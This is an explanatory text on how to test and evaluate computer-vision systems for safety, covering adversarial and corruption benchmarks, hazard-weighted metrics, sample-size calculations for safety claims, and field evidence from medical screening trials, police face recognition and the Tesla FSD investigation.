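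Accuracy also punishes honest answers. When the question mentioned the fault in the image, some models replied that they couldn't tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points for fog and 13 for darkness. Refusing to answer may also explain why two models scored below chance on black images. In a car, "I can't tell" is the right reply to a black image, so the tester needs a second measure:

unsupported answer rate = definite answers / questions whose image holds no usable evidence

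The models in DriveBench are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The selection of questions also favoured scenes that GPT-4o could interpret. But the black-image test is easy to run and works on any model.

A RoboSense track based on DriveBench shows that averages can mislead here too, because recognising a fault in an image, such as blur from rain, is a different skill from understanding the scene despite it. The winning team raised the overall score from the baseline's 43.5 to 61.0 and identified the fault every time. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the scene was 53.1% in the final phase, compared with the baseline's 78.6%.

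### Why adversarial benchmarks carry over unevenly

Robust accuracy counts the answer for each image as either right or wrong. Segmentation has no direct equivalent, because the model labels every pixel, about two million in a two-megapixel image, and some labels are wrong even without an attack. In detection, an attacker can make the model miss a pedestrian, detect one who isn't there, misplace the bounding box or assign the wrong label, and an attack designed for one of these aims may do little to achieve the others. In face recognition, an impostor at a gate tries to cause a false match, while someone on a watch list tries to escape recognition through a false non-match.

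Averages can also hide a successful attack. If an attacker makes a depth model double its estimate of the distance to the car in front, and that car fills 1% of the image, the mean relative error for the whole image rises by only 0.01.

The largest comparison outside classification is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations. It uses each model's lowest score under any attack and its lowest under any synthetic corruption at one severity level. The score is mean overlap for segmentation and mean average precision for detection.

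Attacks with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is common in classification, made almost every segmentation model fail completely, so the results couldn't separate good models from bad ones. Attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm were more informative. Models that did well on ordinary images also tended to resist these attacks, while the link between resisting attacks and handling corruptions was weaker.

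For detectors, precision on ordinary images was strongly related to precision on corrupted images, but resistance to attacks had no clear relation to resistance to corruptions. The second result is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because nearly every detector failed under simulated motion blur and a depth-based fog. The worst-case corruption scores were therefore all close to zero and varied too little to show much correlation with anything.

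Attacks differ in quality between tasks. Segmentation has specialised versions of PGD, called SegPGD and CosPGD. Published attacks on detectors often work only on particular designs, so DetecBench uses general-purpose ones. This makes the comparison fair, but a specialised attack could lower the scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also found that larger models were only moderately more robust, a weaker effect than research on classification had suggested. A manufacturer who picks a large network for its classification results therefore can't assume that a detector built on it will resist attacks.

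### The draft European standards

Two laboratories can compare detection results only if they mean the same thing by "detection". CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18288, *Artificial Intelligence — Taxonomy of AI tasks in computer vision* (2026), is meant to provide shared definitions. It defines about fifty tasks in six groups: image analysis, spatial analysis, analysis over time, image production, video production, and tasks that combine images with other data. It also notes that context affects a task's difficulty, as when detecting pedestrians at night, in heavy rain and at high speed.

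The companion draft, prEN 18281, gives around forty measures and links them to tasks, but it has no section on measuring face analysis or visual question answering, which are both in the taxonomy. For face recognition, testers can use the ISO/IEC biometric standard. For visual question answering, the draft offers only general advice, such as allowing for several acceptable answers, and has no check for answers given without visual evidence.

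The draft describes its measures as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that "do not, on their own, guarantee stable performance across all deployment contexts". For example, a mean overlap of 80% on last summer's photographs can be correct and still be a poor guide to performance this winter. The draft leaves robustness to another document, prEN 18229-2. Under the draft, testers should choose and weight the measures according to the place of use and the consequences of errors.

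Neither document is finished. The explanation of HOTA in prEN 18281 swaps the definitions of misses and false alarms, though this doesn't affect the score, and has "X key types of errors" where a number should be. In Germany, comments closed on 10 June 2026 for prEN 18281, which covers the measures, and on 15 July for prEN 18288, which covers the taxonomy, according to DIN's 2026 notices. DIN issued a German and English edition of the taxonomy, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 4 September, but it was still a draft. CEN's 2026 catalogue pages list publication for March 2027 for prEN 18281 and November 2027 for prEN 18288. Until then the contents can change without notice, so a test report that uses either draft should state the draft's date.

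## How perception errors become hazards, and how much test data a safety claim needs

Average precision and similar scores count errors regardless of their consequences. Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h, and its detector misses a pedestrian 15 m ahead and a parked car 150 m ahead. Each counts as one miss. But the car needs about 13.5 m to stop on a dry road with a reaction time of one second, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. At 30 frames a second, if the detector misses the pedestrian in six frames in a row, the car can no longer stop in time. The detector has about 16 seconds to find the parked car and still have the car stop in time.

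A hazard is a state of the whole car, such as failing to brake for a person. A model's missed detection leads to a hazard only if it lasts past the point where the car has to brake and nothing else, such as radar or an attentive driver, compensates for it. A safety claim therefore has to specify which misses are dangerous and how rare they must be.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

A simple way to weight a miss is by the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. The tester gives each object a weight w and calculates

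weighted miss rate = sum of the weights of missed objects / sum of all weights

If w is one divided by the time to collision, the pedestrian at 15 m counts ten times as much as the parked car at 150 m. The factor of ten is arbitrary, since missing the pedestrian could kill someone and missing the parked car probably has no effect. The usual calculation of time to collision also assumes that all road users keep their current speed and direction. A child waiting at the kerb isn't on a collision course, so she gets no weight, although the car may need to see her before she steps into the road.

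Another approach is to measure how much the detector's errors change the car's planned path. Philion and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). It uses a planner, a program that works out where the car should go next. The planner first receives the true positions of all the objects, then the positions that the detector reports. PKL adds up the differences between the two resulting predictions:

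PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position at a future moment, and the sum runs over several such moments. The planner, a neural network trained on recorded drives, gives a probability for each possible position. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the predictions extend up to four seconds ahead, and a perfect detector scores 0.

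If both predictions for a given moment are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 m, the divergence is half the square of the distance in metres between their centres. If missing the parked car shifts the predicted position by 10 cm, the divergence is 0.005. If missing the pedestrian shifts it by 6 m, because the car drives on instead of stopping, the divergence is 18, which is 3,600 times as large. PKL treats false alarms the same way, so a falsely detected pedestrian in the middle of the road raises the score a lot, while one behind a wall barely changes it.

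However, a large change in the path isn't always dangerous. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that using PKL implicitly assumes a direct link between the change in the path and the consequences of the error. Moving a metre into an empty lane can get the same score as moving a metre towards a cyclist. The paper concentrates instead on planners that give each possible action an explicit reward, so a tester can calculate how much reward the car loses by acting on the detector's errors.

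PKL also needs a planner with some randomness. If a planner always chooses exactly one path, any change in that path makes the divergence infinite, which is why *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids divergences of this kind. The score also depends on the planner. A planner that slows down at every crossing may hide a missed detection that would matter in a faster car, so a manufacturer should use the planner from its own product.

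Finally, testers usually report the mean or median PKL over a whole dataset, which can hide rare, dangerous errors. If a detector's errors would cause a collision in one scene out of 1,000, the median won't show it. A list of the scenes with the highest PKL is more useful, because engineers can check whether each one is really dangerous.

### Closed-loop tests

PKL compares plans that the car never carries out. In an open-loop test like this, the next recorded image is the same whatever the model outputs. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated vehicle acts on the model's output, and the next image shows the result.

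A vehicle can recover from some errors, while others build up, so the largest error is not always the most dangerous. At 100 km/h, an error that points a car 5° off course for a single frame moves it about 8 cm sideways. The next image shows the car slightly off centre, and a working model steers it back. An error of only 0.5° that lasts for four seconds moves the car 97 cm, which may be enough to take it out of its lane.

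In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small wheeled robot whose neural network turns camera images into steering commands. They searched for patterns of small noisy circles that would disrupt the steering when added to the images. They then ran the patterns in a simulator and tried a selection on the physical robot. Of the patterns that caused a failure in simulation, 95% also did so on the physical robot. But only 67% of the patterns that made the physical robot fail had also caused a failure in simulation.

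A failure in this simulator was therefore good evidence of a real problem, but a successful run was much weaker evidence of safety. The percentages come from one robot and from disturbances designed to cause failures, so they may be quite different for a car in rain.

Closed-loop tests can also show how large an error a vehicle can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract, a limit on the vision model's errors within which the vehicle stays safe. For example, if a car must stay at least 30 m behind the vehicle in front, and its camera never overestimates the distance by more than 20%, the car is safe as long as the estimate is at least 36 m. Testers can then check whether the overestimate ever exceeds 20% in the conditions of use.

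Miao and colleagues simulated an adaptive cruise control that used two neural networks, one to find vehicles and one to find lanes, in various kinds of weather. They then added a correction and tested it on 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. At each moment, the corrected system considered the range of situations that could have produced the networks' output, and acted as if it were in the most dangerous one. This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios and made the journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because their estimate of the networks' possible errors, learned from data, was incomplete. Because they selected scenarios that had already gone wrong, the results don't show how often the system would fail on the road.

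### From a hazard to a permitted miss rate

To find out how rare dangerous misses have to be, engineers can start from the hazard and work backwards. Suppose a manufacturer decides to allow 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour of driving, or one in 100,000 hours. The car encounters a pedestrian who requires it to react twice an hour. When the detector misses one, other safeguards, such as radar or the driver, fail to compensate once in 100 times. The rate of dangerous misses is then

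dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate × chance that the safeguards fail

10⁻⁵ = 2 × miss rate × 0.01

so the permitted miss rate is 0.0005, or one in 2,000 encounters. A miss here means that the detector failed to find the pedestrian before the car had to brake. Missing her in a few frames and then finding her in time doesn't count.

The calculation depends heavily on the safeguards. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera can also hide her from the driver. If the safeguards fail half the time in fog, the equation becomes

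10⁻⁵ = 2 × miss rate × 0.5

and the permitted miss rate falls to one in 100,000. The detector has to be 50 times as reliable in the conditions where it is likely to do worst. Multiplying an overall miss rate by an overall failure rate for the safeguards would hide this, because it treats the two kinds of failure as unrelated.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the true miss rate is p and that the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is

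(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester wants enough encounters that a detector with an unacceptable miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result. This is what 95% confidence means here. Setting the chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

This is the rule of three. For a miss rate of one in 2,000, the tester needs 3 × 2,000, or about 6,000, independent encounters without a miss. For the foggy case, the tester needs about 300,000. At two encounters an hour, that is 3,000 hours of ordinary driving and 150,000 hours in fog, which would take a single car about 17 years of driving day and night.

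The required number of encounters rises to about 9,500 if the detector misses one person during the test, and to about 12,600 if it misses two. The tester has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If she extends it after every miss until the result is good enough, a bad detector gets extra chances to pass, and the true confidence falls below 95%.

A detector that barely meets the requirement will usually fail the test. If its true miss rate is exactly one in 2,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 6,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector must miss only about one pedestrian in 57,000. A manufacturer with a fairly good detector may therefore prefer a larger test that allows a few misses.

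To show directly that dangerous misses happen less than once in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer would need 300,000 hours of driving without one. Counting all of the detector's misses reduces this to 3,000 hours, but only by assuming that the safeguards fail just once in 100 times. By the rule of three, supporting that assumption takes about 300 misses for which the safeguards compensate every time. A detector that meets the requirement produces only about one miss per 1,000 hours, so engineers would have to create the misses deliberately, for example by switching off the detector on a test track.

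The amount of test data needed also depends on whether the hourly limit applies to every hour or only on average. The figure of 300,000 assumes that it applies to every hour in fog. If it applies only on average, and one hour in 200 is foggy, the manufacturer can assign half of the permitted dangerous misses to fog and half to clear weather. The permitted miss rate in fog is then one in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 foggy encounters to demonstrate, along with about 12,000 in clear weather. But the rate of dangerous misses in fog could then reach 10⁻³ per hour, 100 times the overall limit. People who live in a foggy valley would bear most of that risk, so a manufacturer should state which version of the limit it has used.

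### Why frames are not encounters

A manufacturer can easily collect 6,000 video frames in an afternoon, but many of them will show the same encounter. If the frames come in groups of k, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent frames that N frames are worth is roughly

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

For 6,000 frames in groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.9, this gives 6,000 / 27.1, or about 220 independent results. If none is a miss, the rule of three supports a miss rate of about one in 74, far short of one in 2,000. The formula comes from calculations of how precisely an average can be estimated, so it is only approximate here. The safest method is to count each pedestrian once, which gives 200 encounters.

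Encounters with different pedestrians aren't always independent either. Suppose the 6,000 encounters come from 120 street corners, with 50 people filmed at each corner in the same light. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results at the same corner reduces the effective number of encounters to about 1,000. Varying the places, dates and weather can therefore add more information than filming more people at the same corners.

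An aviation example shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements for a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign while taxiing. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. The camera takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the vision model finds it in at least six of them. The warning therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more images:

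chance of failure = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here p is the chance of missing the sign in a single image, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives a failure chance of one in 5,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit for p at 10%, which makes the chance of failure about one in 20,000. A vision model that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough, if its mistakes are independent.

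But if the model misses each sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten. This is 500 times the limit, even though the model meets the per-image requirement. Pai acknowledges that video frames are correlated and says engineers may use the formula to set the requirements but not to verify them. Verification has to use realistic sequences. By the rule of three, showing directly that the system misses at most one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

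Pai also estimates how many images are needed to measure the error rate for single images. With at least 26,393 independent images, the measured rate has a 99.9% chance of being within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate. This estimate is pessimistic because it makes no assumptions about how the errors are distributed, so other methods might need fewer images. But even a precise error rate for single images does not show how often errors occur together.

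### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same formula applies to the safety of whole cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

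This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the tester would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Measuring the rate of less serious events takes much less driving because they happen more often. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show a rate no higher than that.

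The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the cars would need to drive only about 64 million miles without a death, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass this test half the time.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish how safe autonomous cars are, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale. Another RAND article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car doesn't change during the test. If a manufacturer changes the software after 200 million miles, those miles were driven by a different system, and someone has to judge how much they still count.

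### Ways to need less data

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing by using prior evidence. Suppose an earlier version of a detector got through 4,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the engineers have good reason to think that half of this evidence also applies to the new version, it counts as 2,000 encounters, and they need only 4,000 new ones instead of 6,000. But retraining a network can make it fail in situations it used to handle. Engineers can look for such changes by running both versions on the same stored images, but how much of the old evidence to count remains a judgement, and a certifier may not accept it.

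Importance sampling concentrates the test on the conditions in which misses are most likely. Suppose that one encounter in 200 happens in fog, that the detector misses 2% of pedestrians there, and that it misses almost none in clear air. The overall miss rate is then one in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would probably include only one miss, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. If the tester makes half of the encounters foggy, she can expect about 100 misses. To correct for the extra fog, she multiplies each miss by

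weight = share of the condition in real use / share of the condition in the test

which is 0.005 / 0.5, or 0.01. The 100 misses count as one, so the estimate is again one in 10,000, but it is now about ten times as precise.

Importance sampling is an efficient way to measure a known weakness, but it depends on knowing where the misses happen and can miss weaknesses elsewhere. Each miss in clear air has a weight of about 2, so one would count as much as 199 misses in fog and triple the estimate. Even if none occur, the 5,000 clear encounters can only show that the miss rate in clear air is below about one in 1,700. The estimate of one in 10,000 therefore relies on other evidence that the detector is very reliable in clear air.

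Probabilistic verification uses data on a vision model's errors to calculate how often the whole system becomes unsafe. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The researchers record runs of the system and count how often the vision model reports each wrong position when the vehicle is in a given place. Each count gives a range of plausible probabilities rather than a single value.
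2. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these ranges with the known behaviour of the controller and the vehicle. It calculates the highest chance of an unsafe run that is consistent with the ranges.
3. For a new environment, the researchers collect new runs and calculate how likely it is that the error probabilities there still fall within the original ranges.

The resulting guarantee has two parts. For example, the manufacturer might have 95% confidence that the ranges cover the new environment, and that if they do, at least 99% of runs are safe. If the new environment is very different, the confidence falls, so the manufacturer can see that the old guarantee may no longer apply.

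The method can save data because perception errors are much more common than crashes. A tester can measure the errors in a modest number of runs, then use a model checker to calculate how they combine. But this only works if the engineers know how the controller and the vehicle behave, and if the model checker's simplified version of the system leaves out nothing important. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on "mountain car", a simple simulation in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. A city street is harder to model because it also contains drivers and pedestrians whose behaviour nobody can specify exactly.

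### Using attacks to bound the failure rate

In 2023, Charles Meyers and two colleagues proposed a way to assess safety with far fewer test images, in a paper that later became part of Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). They argued that safety standards imply tests with between 10 million and a trillion images, which developers can't repeat after every software change. Their method uses attacks, which deliberately alter images to make a model fail. Dust, lens flare, poor light or a faulty sensor might by chance alter an image in the same way. Since an attack searches for the worst possible change, they reasoned, the failure rate under attack is an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. A tester can estimate the rate under attack with a small number of images and reject any model that exceeds the permitted rate.

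The researchers tested the idea on networks for handwritten digits and for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They combined eight kinds of attack with a range of defences, using the same 100 images for every attack. No defence helped against all the attacks, and every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They estimated that the true failure rate was at least 10⁻⁴ per second, based on ordinary images, and, in the worst case, about 10⁻¹ per second for the digits and 10² per second for the photographs. They took a limit of 10⁻⁹ per second from safety standards for life-threatening failures and concluded that all the models were far from safe enough.

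For the photographs, the highest estimate is a million times the lowest. The range is so wide because a worst-case search doesn't sample the conditions of use, so it can't show how often dust or lens flare would cause the same errors. Meyers and his colleagues accept that not every natural disturbance is harmful and leave the gap between the two estimates to later work. But an engineer needs to know the size of that gap to calculate the hazard.

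The failure rate under attack isn't a reliable upper limit either, because thick fog changes an image by far more than the attack budget allows. The researchers also acknowledge that a stronger attack within the budget might succeed where these failed.

The small number of images is also a problem. If a model resisted every attack on 100 independent images, the tester could conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about 3% of such images are vulnerable. To show that fewer than one in 2,000 is vulnerable, the tester would again need about 6,000 images.

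The failure rate is also in the wrong unit for a hazard calculation, which needs failures per encounter or per hour of driving. The researchers divide the number of wrong answers by the time the computer takes to process the images. The same model making the same errors therefore has ten times the failure rate on a computer that is ten times as fast, although the faster computer puts pedestrians in no more danger. The researchers recognise this effect, and also found that some defences reduced the failure rate mainly by slowing the model down.

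The proposal is more useful for comparing versions of a model during development, which the researchers also suggest. A developer can run the same attacks on the same computer after each change and investigate any sudden rise in the failure rate. Meyers later developed a measure that predicts how models will fail under attack, so that developers can discard vulnerable designs early.

If attackers are part of the conditions of use, their success rate belongs in the hazard calculation. Suppose that a border authority accepts one impostor entering the country every ten years, that it expects 20 attempts a year, and that guards catch nine out of ten impostors whom the gate lets through. The gate can then let through at most 5% of impostors, because 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 is 0.1 a year. By the rule of three, the authority would need about 60 realistic attempts without a success to demonstrate this. But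 real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a mask that works will use it again and may sell it to others.

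## Evidence from trials and field use

Testers often can't stage enough encounters to support a safety claim, so some of the evidence has to come from the place where the system will be used. Organisations usually collect this evidence in steps, starting with tests in which the model's output affects nobody.

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model receives live images and stores its answers, but nobody acts on them. A hospital can run a cancer detector this way alongside its radiologists for months, and a carmaker can run a pedestrian detector in cars that people are driving. The model's mistakes harm nobody, and the images come from the same cameras, places and weather as in real use.

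The existing process supplies the ground truth. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the model didn't report, the recording shows a miss. Reviewing every recording would take too long, so testers usually review only the cases where the model and the people disagreed. This leaves out the errors that both made. A formula that biologists use to count wild animals gives a rough estimate of the total, including the cases that everyone missed:

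total ≈ found by people × found by the model / found by both

Suppose radiologists find 90 cancers, the model finds 80, and 72 of these are the same. The estimated total number of cancers is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100. Together they found 98, leaving about two that neither found. This estimate assumes that the radiologists and the model miss cancers independently, but faint tumours are hard for both to detect, so the number missed by both is probably higher.

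Testing a model silently, without letting its output affect care, can't show how people will respond to it. It also can't always show whether the model is right. If the model marks a possible tumour that the radiologists didn't see, the hospital has to call the patient back to check, and the model's output then affects her care.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In a prospective trial, researchers choose the participants and the measures before they collect the data. They can also let the model's answers affect what happens next, which may expose problems that tests on stored images don't.

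Google's eye-screening system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who typically replied within one or two weeks, whereas a model could answer at once. In earlier tests, models of this kind detected more than 90% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and cleared more than 90% of people without it (specificity).

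For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses using the system. To guard against wrong answers, the system rejected images below a set quality. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of the images were rejected.

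A patient whose picture was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. If each patient has one picture per eye and the system rejects 20% of pictures independently, 36% of patients would have at least one picture rejected. The real share would be lower if a dark room tends to spoil both of a patient's pictures, but it could still be well above 20%.

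The system also had to upload each picture, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. These findings are consistent with the laboratory results, which measure how well a model reads pictures it has received and accepted.

During the trial, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The change reduced unnecessary journeys and did not require retraining the model.

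*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) later reported the system's accuracy in the national screening programme. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Other specialists established the ground truth, so the researchers could assess both the system and the regional specialists.

In real clinics, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs (95.4% and 95.5%). The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some because of ungradable images or poor eyesight, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of those referrals were necessary.

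### A randomised trial in breast screening

A trial can also compare patients examined with the model to patients examined without it. The Swedish trial MASAI did this for mammograms, or breast X-rays. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

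The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

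A screening test can't reveal the cancers it misses, so the researchers followed the women for two years. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table shows the main results.

| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
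| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than double reading, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore narrowly passed, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers. A difference of 11 cancers is too small to support the claim of "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

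The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. In this trial,

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, an increase of 29%. Sensitivity therefore rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish the two groups.

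The clearest practical gain was in the radiologists' workload. Lund University reports that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. Because radiologists are in short supply, a hospital could reasonably adopt the program for this reduction alone. But MASAI tested one program together with Swedish radiologists, so it doesn't show how the program would perform without them.

Random assignment made the two groups alike apart from how their scans were read. PRAIM, a German study (Eisemann et al., 2025), was much larger, with 463,094 women, but radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but they couldn't rule out that the radiologists' choices explain part of the gap.

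### Police face recognition in Britain

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a police camera with a watchlist. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) of Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Volunteers whose faces were on the watchlist walked past the cameras during police deployments, so the testers knew who should trigger an alert.

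At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers. About one passer-by in 6,000 triggered a false alert with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. Both rates amount to about one false match per 60 million comparisons, so the risk of a false alert grew in proportion to the watchlist's size, as the formula for independent comparisons predicts.

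At thresholds below 0.6, the system produced significantly more false alerts for Black people than for white or Asian people. At 0.6, the differences weren't statistically significant. The Metropolitan Police have relied on that result to defend the system against accusations of bias, but the surveillance researcher Pete Fussey has objected that the test produced too few false alerts to support the claim.

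Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups walk past and the system produces 15 false alerts, ten for one group and five for the other. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time. A test of this size would therefore probably fail to detect that a system misidentified one group twice as often as the other, and could rule out only a much larger difference.

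Street use provides more data, but the correct result is known for fewer of the faces scanned. In their 2025 annual report on live face recognition, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among just over three million faces. Officers can usually establish that an alert is false by checking the person's identity. But nobody knows when a wanted person walks past without an alert, so these records contain no miss rate. The NPL's test with volunteers does provide a miss rate, although the volunteers had no reason to lower their heads or cover their faces.

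Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged were Black. The strength of this as evidence of bias depends on who walked past the cameras. If the system treated everyone alike and a quarter of the passers-by were Black, at least eight of the ten people wrongly flagged would be Black in about one in 2,400 such sets of alerts. If half the passers-by were Black, this would happen in about one in 18. To check for bias in street use, an operator therefore also needs to estimate the crowd's racial make-up.

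A later NPL test found larger differences between ethnic groups in separate software that police use to search the national database for a face from a stored picture. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Results for one police system therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, or to the same system at a lower threshold. The Home Office responded to the test by saying it had bought a new algorithm.

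### Limited release and reports from users

A company can release a system to a small group before releasing it to everyone. Suppose a carmaker activates a new pedestrian detector in 1,000 cars, and each drives for an hour a day. After 30 days without a dangerous miss, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours, and the company can extend the release. If a serious failure occurs, it can withdraw the detector while few people are using it.

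The ground truth comes from crash reports, recordings and driver takeovers. It omits near misses that nobody noticed and conditions that didn't occur during the release. The first users may also be enthusiasts who watch the system more closely than later buyers do.

After full release, the number of encounters grows enormously, but the company rarely has the staff or the recordings to check them all, so it depends on complaints, crash reports and whatever data the product sends back.

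### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras to work well.

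The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla reported further crashes in similar conditions in its answers to the agency. In each of these further crashes, FSD gave no warning or warned too late, and it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

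A late warning may not give a driver enough time to stop. A driver who reacts within one second needs about 85 m to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. At that speed, the car covers 85 m in about three seconds, so a later warning can reduce the force of the crash but not prevent it by braking. A driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer than a second to react. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene.

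There may have been more crashes than the nine in the data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a rate for poor visibility would also require the number of miles driven in fog, glare or dust, which those figures won't show. Without that rate, the crashes show that the warning system can fail in dangerous ways, but not how often it does or whether drivers without FSD would have crashed less.

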